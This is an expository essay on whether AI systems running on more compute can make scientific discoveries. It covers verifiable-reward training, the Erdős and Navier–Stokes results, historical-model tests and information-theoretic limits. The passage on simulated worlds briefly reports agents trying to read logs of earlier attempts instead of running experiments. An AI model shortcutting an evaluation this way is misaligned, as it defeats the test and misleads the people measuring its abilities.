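# Can computing power produce new scientific insight, and what would follow if it did?

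## What it means for science to come out of computing power

Science comes out of computing power when people obtain new and important scientific results mainly by running AI systems on more computer chips, with little human effort behind each result. Informally, people say that science "falls out of GPUs". A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and most AI systems run on GPUs. Researchers call the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system "compute". If science can come out of computing power, an institute that wants more discoveries can rent more chips instead of hiring more scientists.

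Engineers call a program compute-bound when the processor's speed determines how long it takes to run. The blog post *what if we make research compute-bound?* (2026) applies the term to science. It acknowledges that research feels like confusion from the inside, as experiments fail and the metric turns out to be wrong, but describes the underlying method as a fairly simple loop: take a current model of the world, find where it is uncertain, and propose explanations. A computer can run a loop, but people dispute how many of these steps it can do well.

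Computer security offers a case close to the informal picture. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked its Mythos Preview model to find serious software flaws overnight and woke to a complete, working attack. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026 by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, collects several such accounts and cautions that a generic request can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

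### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim is that AI makes scientists faster, while they still choose the questions and judge the results. Hardly anyone disputes this. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, which biologists had been trying to do for fifty years. Manyika (2026), a senior executive at Google, reports in *Introductory Notes* that more than 3.3 million scientists have used its predicted structures. Acceleration on that scale matters a good deal, but human working hours remain the bottleneck, limiting the whole process however fast the other steps become.

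The stronger, problem-solving claim is that an AI system can find an answer nobody had to a problem that people pose. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials meets a certain simple condition, then another polynomial map can undo it. Stephen Smale had put it on his 1998 list of eighteen problems for the next century. Because mathematicians already cared about this old question, the case is no evidence that a model would have come up with it.

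In the strongest form, autonomy, the AI system chooses the questions, answers them and builds on the answers without human direction. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that integrate the whole research cycle, from forming hypotheses through designing and running experiments to revising theories. He excludes predictive models like AlphaFold, however valuable their predictions, because people give them the problem, the training data and the measure of success. Writing a research paper is not enough to qualify a language model either.

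Arguments about AI and science often confuse these claims. An enthusiast may cite a solved conjecture as evidence of autonomous science, while a sceptic may dismiss the solution because the machine did not choose the conjecture. Computing power alone could produce science only if AI were autonomous. If AI can only solve problems, people must still supply good questions, and they could run short of them even with unlimited compute.

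### How the systems work

A language model is an AI system that writes and reasons by producing text piece by piece. To train one, a company runs it over large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as code or search. King describes how an agent splits a goal into subtasks, looks for information, writes and runs software, checks the results, finds errors and changes its plan.

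Training compute is used to make a model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model on each problem. Inference compute grows when the model writes out longer reasoning or makes more attempts. *Questions about the Future of AI*, an April 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that OpenAI's o3 model, at its most expensive setting, wrote 43 million words per task on ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles. Scores kept improving as the model wrote more, but each equal gain required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Patel admitted that he could not see what the model was still working out so late.

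Models get much of their current skill at using inference compute from reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a verifier, which is any procedure that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, accepts or rejects each attempt. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the accepted attempts more likely, and repeats this over many problems. The model doesn't need to be shown solutions, but it does need to succeed occasionally. Patel points out that learning can stall if no attempt earns a reward, and that a smarter model copes better with rare rewards because its first guesses are more sensible.

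For software, a verifier can be a set of tests that the program must pass. For mathematics, the strictest verifier is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write proofs so that a computer can check every step. A model can submit thousands of failed proofs to Lean without taking up any of a mathematician's time. However, Lean can't check whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Sharing knowledge and creating it

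The source of the training signal also affects whether a model can surpass human experts. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes language models that share knowledge from those that create it. Developers train knowledge-sharing models on human judgement, using labels from paid raters or customers, and knowledge-creating models against ground truth, such as whether a proof is valid or how fast a program runs.

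If a model trained on human ratings produces a better answer than its raters can recognise, they have no reason to score it above a familiar one and may well score it lower. Training therefore does nothing to make such answers more common. Cunningham concludes that these models solve problems up to the limits of human expertise and rarely beyond. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any mathematician could have found it, so training with one can keep rewarding improvement beyond those limits.

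Cunningham uses cost to distinguish sharing knowledge from creating it. Let c(i, t) be the cost at which person i can do task t. A model that shares everyone's knowledge lowers the cost of each task to the minimum of c(i, t) over all people, which is like always having the right specialist at hand. That is very useful to a lawyer with a medical question and much less useful to the leading specialist. Creating knowledge means lowering the cost of at least some tasks below that minimum.

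Knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models differ in how much they gain from more compute. One query to a knowledge-sharing model gives roughly the answer an expert would give, and further queries add little, because the model is already at the limit of what people know. With a knowledge-creating model, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on a single problem if the solution applies widely. Cunningham's examples include AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its measured performance. Unlike AlphaFold, which does one job, AlphaEvolve can be adapted fairly quickly to almost any problem that comes with a score.

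Cunningham describes a continuum between knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating models, and mentions research on "transcendence", in which models trained on human data outperform the humans who produced it. A knowledge-sharing model might also discover something without ground truth, by combining two facts when no single expert knew both. Ground truth only removes a limit on performance; the model must still be good enough to find right answers. The argument does give a reason to expect knowledge-creating models to surpass experts regularly, but only in fields where a verifier exists.

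### An old hope

The wish to make discovery depend more on procedure than on talent is four centuries old. In *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon promised a method that would "level wit and intellect", much as a compass lets almost anyone draw a good circle, which takes a steady and practised hand to do freehand. In another translation, he asks for the business of the mind to "be done as if by machinery". He compared scholars who relied on greater numbers or sharper minds to men trying to move an obelisk with their bare hands. Anyone watching would think the men mad, he wrote, and madder still if they sent for more men, or stronger ones, or had everyone's arms oiled.

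In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem took the idea further by proposing to farm information. The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* describes the scheme as a controlled biological evolution in which the genetic information of microorganisms stands for theories, and quotes Lem's principle that "information should develop from information, just as organisms develop from organisms". Lem preferred evolution to exhaustive search because exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. By his reckoning, a computer of his day could run through every value of five variables in two hours, but six variables would occupy thirty thousand such computers for decades. He also saw that someone farming information might use the results without caring how evolution had produced them.

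Working programs came soon after. In the BACON project, which King dates to a 1987 book by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues, a program used simple rules of thumb to look for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio; if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. From each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and orbital period, P, it first formed D/P, because both rise together. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplied the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. Astronomers already knew this law, and people had chosen the variables for the program. King credits BACON with showing that a machine could carry out part of scientific discovery as a series of explicit operations.

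Other work produced new results. In 1986 Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that did not cite each other and hypothesized that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers and toes. King's own machine, Adam, ran experiments on the functions of genes in yeast. It stored background knowledge and rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, carried them out with laboratory robots, and updated the probability of each hypothesis using the results. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through such cycles. But he helped build Adam, and its autonomy was narrow because people had chosen yeast genetics as its subject and designed the language in which it expressed its hypotheses.

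Building systems like these took much expert labour. Manyika says the expert systems of the period, which ran on rules taken from specialists, were stalling by the late 1980s because extracting the rules was slow and expensive. He also recalls the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that building human knowledge into AI helps for a while but then holds progress back, and that general learning methods work better in the long run. General methods are the ones that improve with more compute, and they separate the present claim from Lem's or King's early work.

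### From no discoveries to a rate of discovery

As late as the spring of 2025, the obvious objection was that language models had not discovered anything. More than a year earlier, Patel had raised this with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised nearly all of human knowledge would surely notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure, and he asked why the models had not made one such connection. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a February post on an economics blog, took up the puzzle. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and nobody had asked them, but was now less sure, and relayed Patel's report that he had received no good answer.

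Interconnects' *Deep Research, information vs. insight, and the nature of science* also described a "reckoning" over what language models would ever be able to do, since no breakthrough had followed even the release of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for searching sources and writing reports. The newsletter relayed a test that the researcher Ross Taylor had imagined but lacked the compute to run: train a model only on documents up to 1905 and see whether it can arrive at special relativity.

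In one of the replies Patel discussed in his April essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people miss obvious connections too (few notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the city), because they see a link only when they have both ideas in mind together, and there are far too many pairs to try. Patel answered that people still find links between fields, with much less knowledge to draw on. Another correspondent believed that well-read humans had already found the easy connections. Patel thought this was implausible, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of facts.

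His arithmetic is right, but it also supports Alexander's argument. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Many good pairs must remain unfound, but they lie among an enormous number of worthless ones, so a larger memory is little use without a quick way to tell which pairs are worth keeping. Patel himself suspected a different cause, that models learn too inefficiently from few examples. He also noticed that his question could support either side. Perhaps the models were not truly intelligent, or perhaps, once they were, their vast knowledge would let them far surpass us.

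By July 2026 the worry had changed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) said the biggest question for policymakers and science funders was how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. In August METR took it as established that language models make novel discoveries in many domains, and quoted Patel's remark as the view of "just last year". It asked how much the overall rate of discovery had risen. The rise was sharp for software vulnerabilities and less clear elsewhere.

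METR tentatively attributes the change to the move to training on verifiable rewards. The timing fits this explanation, since Cunningham wrote in February 2026 that such training had become more popular over the previous eighteen months and that announced discoveries had increased alongside it. But models, agents and budgets were all improving over the same period, so the timing alone cannot establish the cause. The kind of discovery also fits, because METR's records cover software flaws, mathematical problems and faster algorithms, where answers are comparatively easy to check. Patel had asked for something closer to Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, and testing a medical hypothesis of that sort requires a trial on patients.

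## What counts as a new insight

Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, the discovery of a software flaw and the Jacobian counterexample were all new, but scientists value them for different reasons. "New insight" can mean at least four things. A new fact is something true that nobody knew, such as a flaw in a particular program. A new solution answers a question people had already asked. A new method works on problems beyond the one its inventor had in mind. A new concept changes which questions people can ask. Once Einstein had described gravity as the curvature of space and time, physicists could ask how strongly a star curves them, a question that makes no sense in Newton's theory.

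A discovery is a true, previously unknown result, such as a new fact or solution, whether or not anyone understands why it holds. An insight is a new idea that explains a result or helps people find other results. Methods and concepts usually qualify as insights, but a solution qualifies only if it comes with such an idea. For instance, a bare counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that the conjecture is false without explaining why.

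The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), sorted creativity into three kinds by the process that leads to an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did with two sets of medical papers. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a branch of mathematics, and finds things the style allows but nobody has yet produced. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, which allows thoughts that were impossible before. Geometers did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found other consistent geometries.

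Boden's kinds correspond only roughly to the four senses, because hers are kinds of process and the senses are kinds of product. Combining and exploring mostly lead to facts and solutions, and sometimes to methods. The largest new concepts come from transformation. More compute clearly helps with combining and exploring, since a computer can try more combinations or search further within fixed rules. It is much less clear what a computer should search through when the rules themselves have to change.

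### Whether a discoverer needs a mind

Philosophers also disagree about what a discoverer has to be like. According to Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, scientists readily credit AI systems with breakthroughs, but most philosophers are more reserved. Duede and Friedman use "Cognitivist" for the view that only someone with certain mental capacities can make a discovery. The capacities usually proposed are competence in the field, awareness of the limits of that competence, and general knowledge of the domain.

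Two examples make it plausible that scientific discovery requires competence. In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an struck pieces of the Terracotta Army. In 2004, palaeontologists who had spent years searching rocks in the Canadian Arctic found *Tiktaalik*, a fossil fish with a mobile neck and sturdy ribs. They had expected such a link between fish and land animals to exist. Most people would say that the palaeontologists made a scientific discovery and that the farmers only found something. Competence explains the difference, since the palaeontologists knew what was missing from the fossil record and where to look.

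A language model does poorly by this standard, because nobody can see in detail how it reached an answer, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced it. Duede and Friedman note that not knowing how a model works out its answers can at most justify suspending judgement about whether it is competent.

Duede and Friedman's main counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a recurring bit of "scruff" in the chart recordings of a new radio telescope. She could not explain it or say which theory it contradicted, but she kept collecting data and took it to Antony Hewish, and the source turned out to be the first known pulsar. It would be absurd to deny that she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman therefore propose that discovery means getting past an "epistemic gap". A discoverer either reveals a gap by bringing an anomaly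 to light, or bridges one by solving a well-specified problem that had been out of reach. An AI system can do both, though they add that this would not make it a scientist or a candidate for prizes.

The pulsar case is less decisive than it looks. The competence principle that Duede and Friedman quote applies to a "subject (or group)", and Bell Burnell and Hewish together had plenty of competence. A Cognitivist could also lower the standard of competence, because telling a real signal from ordinary noise is already a skill. But both arguments also strengthen the AI system's case. A model and the mathematicians who check its proof also form a competent group, and a model that abandons a failing approach shows modest skill. The farmers are a problem for the opposite view, that only the result matters, because they also found something unexpected and important.

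In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it increasingly hard to distinguish between tool, collaborator and discoverer. Who gets the credit matters little to someone deciding whether to buy more compute, since a proof is equally true either way. A system's capacities still matter in practice, because if it cannot tell which of its results are important, somebody else has to.

### Points one unit apart

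In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős wanted to know how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat sheet.

Placing n points in a row, each one unit from the next, gives n − 1 pairs of points one unit apart. A large square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each interior point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Choosing a longer distance as the unit gives more. A step of 1 across and 8 up has length √65, because 1 + 64 = 65, and so does a step of 4 across and 7 up, because 16 + 49 = 65. Counting every direction, each interior point has 16 others at distance √65, so shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about 8n pairs. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in many more ways, so the number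 of pairs per point can grow without limit as the grid grows, though more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the largest possible count is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Disproving this requires showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. No finite list of examples could show that, so a computer could not have settled the question by trying arrangements one at a time. The model had to find an argument covering infinitely many of them.

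RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* reports that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin refined the result and that the Fields Medalist Tim Gowers called it a milestone in AI mathematics. In Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan goes further, calling it a real conceptual advance. He says the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions but was still combining ideas already in the mathematical literature, and that nothing in it resembled Einstein's leaps. On his account, the result is a new solution with a little conceptual novelty.

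### A fluid whose speed becomes infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, friction and outside forces. Cook explains in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that the famous problem about them is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. The problem is not to find a formula that solves the equations or to compute numerical solutions, which engineers have done for decades. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach unlimited speed, so a blow-up would show where the equations stop describing them.

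The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. A and B say that a fluid with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats in every direction (B). C and D say that in those same spaces, some smooth starting state and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C, and with it D, which the company had also checked in Lean. The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* covers every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and the force is smooth and acts only in a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's top speed grows without limit while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

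The theorem therefore leaves A and B undecided. According to Scientific American, most experts write the problem without the force because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blow-up occurs. A result about unforced fluids would be closer to what they had in mind. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster have since announced an unforced blow-up.

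Any flow satisfies the equations if one defines the outside force as whatever is left over when the flow is substituted into them. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth. At the centre of OpenAI's flow, a spinning column of fluid spirals inward and shrinks towards a point. Let τ be the time remaining before the blow-up, and h a fixed positive number below 1/100. The column's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h), and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h). Its volume is therefore proportional to τ^(3/2−h). Its energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, or τ^(1/2−3h), which falls to zero. The energy stays finite because the volume of fast-moving fluid shrinks quickly enough to offset the increase in speed.

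With only this column and the calmer fluid outside it, the leftover force would become infinite in the ring where the two join. The proof cancels the infinite part with rapid pulses in the fluid. In a pulse, some fluid moves outward while spinning faster than its surroundings, and some moves inward while spinning more slowly. Both movements carry spin outward, so the pulses transport momentum even though their average velocity is zero. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the difference in speed between neighbouring layers makes it grow, and friction later damps it. Two families of pulses together supply the missing transport of momentum around and along the column. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms, so the leftover force is smooth.

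Much of this has precedents. OpenAI's paper cites earlier work on instabilities in rotating flows and on using oscillations to produce a chosen internal stress. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives most weight to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who sought to build a blow-up from an infinite cascade of well-behaved layers. Their combined force was too rough to meet the Clay conditions, and the remaining step was to find a smooth one. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, told the magazine that those two were the heroes of the story. People still dispute the credit, but the proof is clearly a new solution to a famous problem, and it builds on an approach that humans had started.

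### The charge that AI mathematics has no new concepts

Some sceptics accept that such proofs are correct and important but deny that they contain new ideas. In their view, AI mathematics up to and including the Navier–Stokes result consists of counterexamples and similar constructions, which are extremely laborious to put together but use known approaches and pieces in predictable ways. They argue that when a great mathematician does great work, other experts have to learn a new way of thinking, and often a new vocabulary, before they can follow it. An expert with the right background can follow an AI proof without that slow process, they say, if it comes with a decent explanation.

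The sceptics also point to the order in which results have appeared. New concepts can be small, so if inventing them just took more of the ability used to assemble proofs, models should have produced a few small concepts before a proof as large as the Navier–Stokes one. The sceptics see no sign of such concepts, and infer that inventing them takes a different ability, which more compute may not improve.

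Mullainathan's reading of the unit distance proof challenges the argument from timing. If he is right that the model introduced small new abstractions in May, the small concepts did come before the large proof. This is one expert's judgement, and a sceptic can answer that an abstraction useful inside a single proof is not yet a concept. Both sides would then agree that the model made something new and disagree only about how big it has to be to count.

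Another reply is that most human research would fail the same test. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to look for a blow-up in a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder, and according to Quanta Magazine, similar techniques then became the dominant approach to such problems. Nobody disputes that the mathematicians who applied them were doing research. This is a fair defence of AI systems as mathematicians, but fields also depend on the rare people who depart from the dominant approach, as Martínez-Zoroa did in his 2021 dissertation. The reply includes no example of a model doing that.

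How other mathematicians use a proof is better evidence of new insight than how novel it looks. Lei and Ren wrote a two-part exposition of OpenAI's argument and then, by 27 November 2026, a simplified proof of their own. They replaced the long chain of corrections with a different kind of calculation and removed several stages, but they kept two of OpenAI's ideas. One is a way to alter the vortex in one region without disturbing it elsewhere, by making five integrals cancel. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of pulses can supply the required momentum. So at least two parts of the proof were worth reusing, although so far only in another proof of the same theorem.

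The result has also raised the new question of what happens when the force must be analytic. OpenAI's construction uses the fact that a smooth force can vanish at a point, along with all its rates of change, and still be nonzero nearby. Analytic forces obey a stricter condition, so one that vanishes in this way at a point must also be zero everywhere around it. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) studies the analytic case for flows with the same general shape. By the test of opening a way to further results, then, the Navier–Stokes proof does contain some insight, but that insight lies in its methods, and no one has yet pointed to a new concept in it.

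### Asking a model for relativity

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives a theoretical reason to expect that new concepts will be hard for language models to produce. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies a rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but argues that they have no mechanism for abduction. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Too few observations pointed to the theory for anyone to have reached it by generalising from data. Einstein could not have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms.

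Zahavy wrote this in January 2026. The mathematical results that followed do not refute him, because they all start from accepted axioms, but they do make his division look less sharp. Before anyone could deduce that a shrinking vortex with two families of pulses has a smooth leftover force, the vortex and the pulses had to be proposed. Proposing an object that might work and then checking it is at least similar to abduction.

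Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*. New concepts come partly from practical problems and neighbouring fields, and partly from a theory's own logic and standards of beauty. Today's AI systems have limited access to that context, so they lack "taste", a sense of where questions come from and why they are timely. Limited access to context would be easier to fix than a missing kind of reasoning.

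A historical test, like the one Ross Taylor imagined for special relativity, could help decide between these views. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a knowledge cut-off of 1911, with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, as the target. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. To pass the test, an AI system would have to produce an idea that is new to it and that we already know was new in history when Einstein had it, so the examiners could recognise a good answer.

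It isn't enough to ask a current model to pretend that it is 1911. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave an open model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. Three of the five pairs came from history, including Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies against Lorentz's, and the researchers constructed the other two as controls. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names. When the researchers replaced the names, it scored 48%, about the same as guessing. They concluded that it was recalling the episodes, not judging them. Some results fit that conclusion less well. The model's score also fell sharply on the constructed pairs, which it could hardly have remembered from history, and it stayed at 100% on Einstein and Lorentz without the names. Still, the experiment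 shows how much a familiar name can inflate a model's apparent judgement.

Several people have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Zhang describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on pre-1900 text. He gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity. One answer about the photoelectric effect suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. It mostly failed, producing plausible imitations of old physics prose.

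Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model, talkie, on text from before 1931. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they take up Hassabis's question about general relativity and also ask whether such models can invent things from after their cut-off. They had trouble with dates because old documents carry wrong ones and digitisation introduces errors. Zhang reports that the model could sometimes correctly answer questions about the 1950s.

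*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured how well such models predict text from before and after their cut-offs. It used the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. The basic version of talkie needed 1.14 bits for earlier text and 1.61 for later text, an increase of 41%. A modern model with a 2023 cut-off showed almost the same increase. So talkie's training text does mostly stop at its cut-off, but a few leaked pages about relativity would be enough to spoil the test and would barely change this average.

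We have learned little from failures so far because the models are small. Talkie, the largest of the historical models in that comparison, has 13 billion parameters, and one with a 1900 cut-off had 3.3 billion. Nobody would expect a modern model of that size to do original physics, even if it were trained on all of today's textbooks. Developers cannot simply scale these models up, because the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. A failure would be informative if a historical model could already do the ordinary physics of its day as well as a good student.

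A pass would also need careful interpretation, especially if the target were special relativity. Lorentz had published the central formulas by 1904. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) describes how Wilhelm Wien restated them that July in a short German article, almost a year before Einstein submitted his paper. Poincaré had by then stated the principle of relativity in general form, according to *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025). Einstein's formulas matched Lorentz's, but his contribution was conceptual. He attributed the contraction of moving objects to the nature of space and time, rather than adding it as a special assumption to explain away a failed experiment. A model that produced the right equations might therefore only have combined published work. To pass, it would have to produce Einstein's interpretation and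 explain why that interpretation was better.

A 1911 cut-off removes less than it seems to, since Einstein had already published the core of the lift argument in 1907. The examiner can also help too much. Someone who shows a model the photoelectric effect and asks for an explanation has already used hindsight to choose the anomaly that mattered. If the model writes a thousand answers and the examiner picks the one that resembles relativity, the examiner has supplied the judgement as well. A model would pass convincingly if it picked the problem out of the whole physics of its time and backed its own answer over the alternatives.

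Simulated worlds avoid some of these difficulties, because their laws need not appear in any published text. Zhang reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many artificial planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system instead of finding Newton's. The model was specialised for orbits, so the result does not directly apply to large language models. For language model agents, ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, has built simulators with hidden rules that an agent must work out by experiment. Leaks occurred here too, because in early runs agents that could see old logs sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of investigating the world themselves.

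*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends both kinds of test. It adds that if AI systems passed them but still produced no comparable theory of the real world, the reason might be that physics has few simple theories left that anyone can test by experiment.

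## Whether computation alone can yield new knowledge

A historical test shows only what one model can do. Some people use arguments from mathematics and computer science to try to settle in principle what any model could discover, however much compute it had. The most common sceptical argument is that a computer only rearranges what people put into it.

### The argument that computation cannot add information

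Claude Shannon's theory of information makes this argument precise. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces our uncertainty about X. Let X be a fact about the world, let Y be the data people have collected about it, and let a program compute Z from Y without looking at the world again. The data-processing inequality states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so Z holds no more information about X than Y does. For example, if two number plates would have produced the same blurred photograph, no sharpening software can tell which plate was on the car. The sceptic applies the same reasoning to a model's training text and concludes that the model can never contain more knowledge about the world than the text did.

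The inequality is a theorem, and it settles some questions. Nobody can calculate the result of a coin toss that left no trace in the data, and much of science depends on facts that only new observations can supply. Cunningham expects harder thinking to replace data only where the world has a simple underlying structure.

Mathematical questions are different because their answers are not uncertain in Shannon's sense. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so by Shannon's measure, finding out that they are 83 and 97 adds zero bits for anyone who already has the number. Most people would still say they had learned something by finding out the factors.

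This is an old puzzle about deduction. The premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, in the sense that the conclusion can't be false if they are true, yet people work for years to derive conclusions and are often surprised by them. If the data-processing argument ruled out mathematical discovery by AI systems, it would also rule it out for mathematicians, most of whom work from axioms that have hardly changed in a century. Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the computation needed to derive a conclusion.

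### Information for an observer with limited compute

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that accounts for the computation required. They trace the puzzle to the assumption that the observer receiving the information has unlimited compute. Such an observer would gain nothing from a trained chess program, because it could work out perfect play from the rules at once. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its rules and training method are simple to describe, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about how to play well. Getting from that description to the network takes thousands of hours of chip time, so the two are very different for an observer with limited compute.

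Their definition treats learning as compression. Fix a time limit, and consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data X within that limit. To send someone the data, you could first send the program, which takes |P| bits, and then the data in a code based on the program's probabilities. The best program is the one that minimises the expected total:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can find in it. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. A long series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than the very short one that assigns every outcome the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 also has almost none, because a short program predicts all of it.

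By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. If the key has k bits and the string has n, the string's Shannon entropy is at most k, but its time-bounded entropy is close to n. This assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. However, the generator adds only apparent randomness, and a discovery needs structure.

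Finzi and colleagues looked for structure in cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15 the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as they trained, and learned a lot of structure. The three programs are almost equally short and used the same amount of compute, so computation from a very simple start can produce either learnable structure or noise.

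Epiplexity doesn't measure importance, and Finzi and colleagues say the structure it measures is not guaranteed to help with any particular task. Their work counters the claim that computation can never add anything, but it doesn't show that more computation will add something valuable.

The researchers also address the related claim that a model trained to predict human text can at best match its writers. A crime novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the murderer's name has to infer it from those clues. To study this, they ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. The model learned to infer the hidden cells from parts of the result it had already seen. But the compute it needed grew exponentially with the number h of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying all 2^h possibilities.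 A model can therefore learn to do more than the process that produced its data, but the compute required may rise very steeply.

### A search that always succeeds

If a verifier exists, some method is certain to find an answer eventually. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin studied problems where, given x, one must find a y of roughly comparable length that passes a quick test, such as finding a proof of limited length. Trying every y would work, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm whose running time, apart from a small addition, is within a constant factor of the best possible.

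The method is to search through all possible programs, giving each program ℓ bits long the fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computer's time. The programs take turns because some never stop, and a computer that ran them one after another would get stuck on the first of those. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the verifier tests it. If some program of length ℓ solves the problem in T steps, it will have had those T steps by the time the computer has done 2^ℓ × T steps in total. Achille and Soatto point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) that the factor 2^ℓ depends only on the length of the best program, but can be astronomically large.

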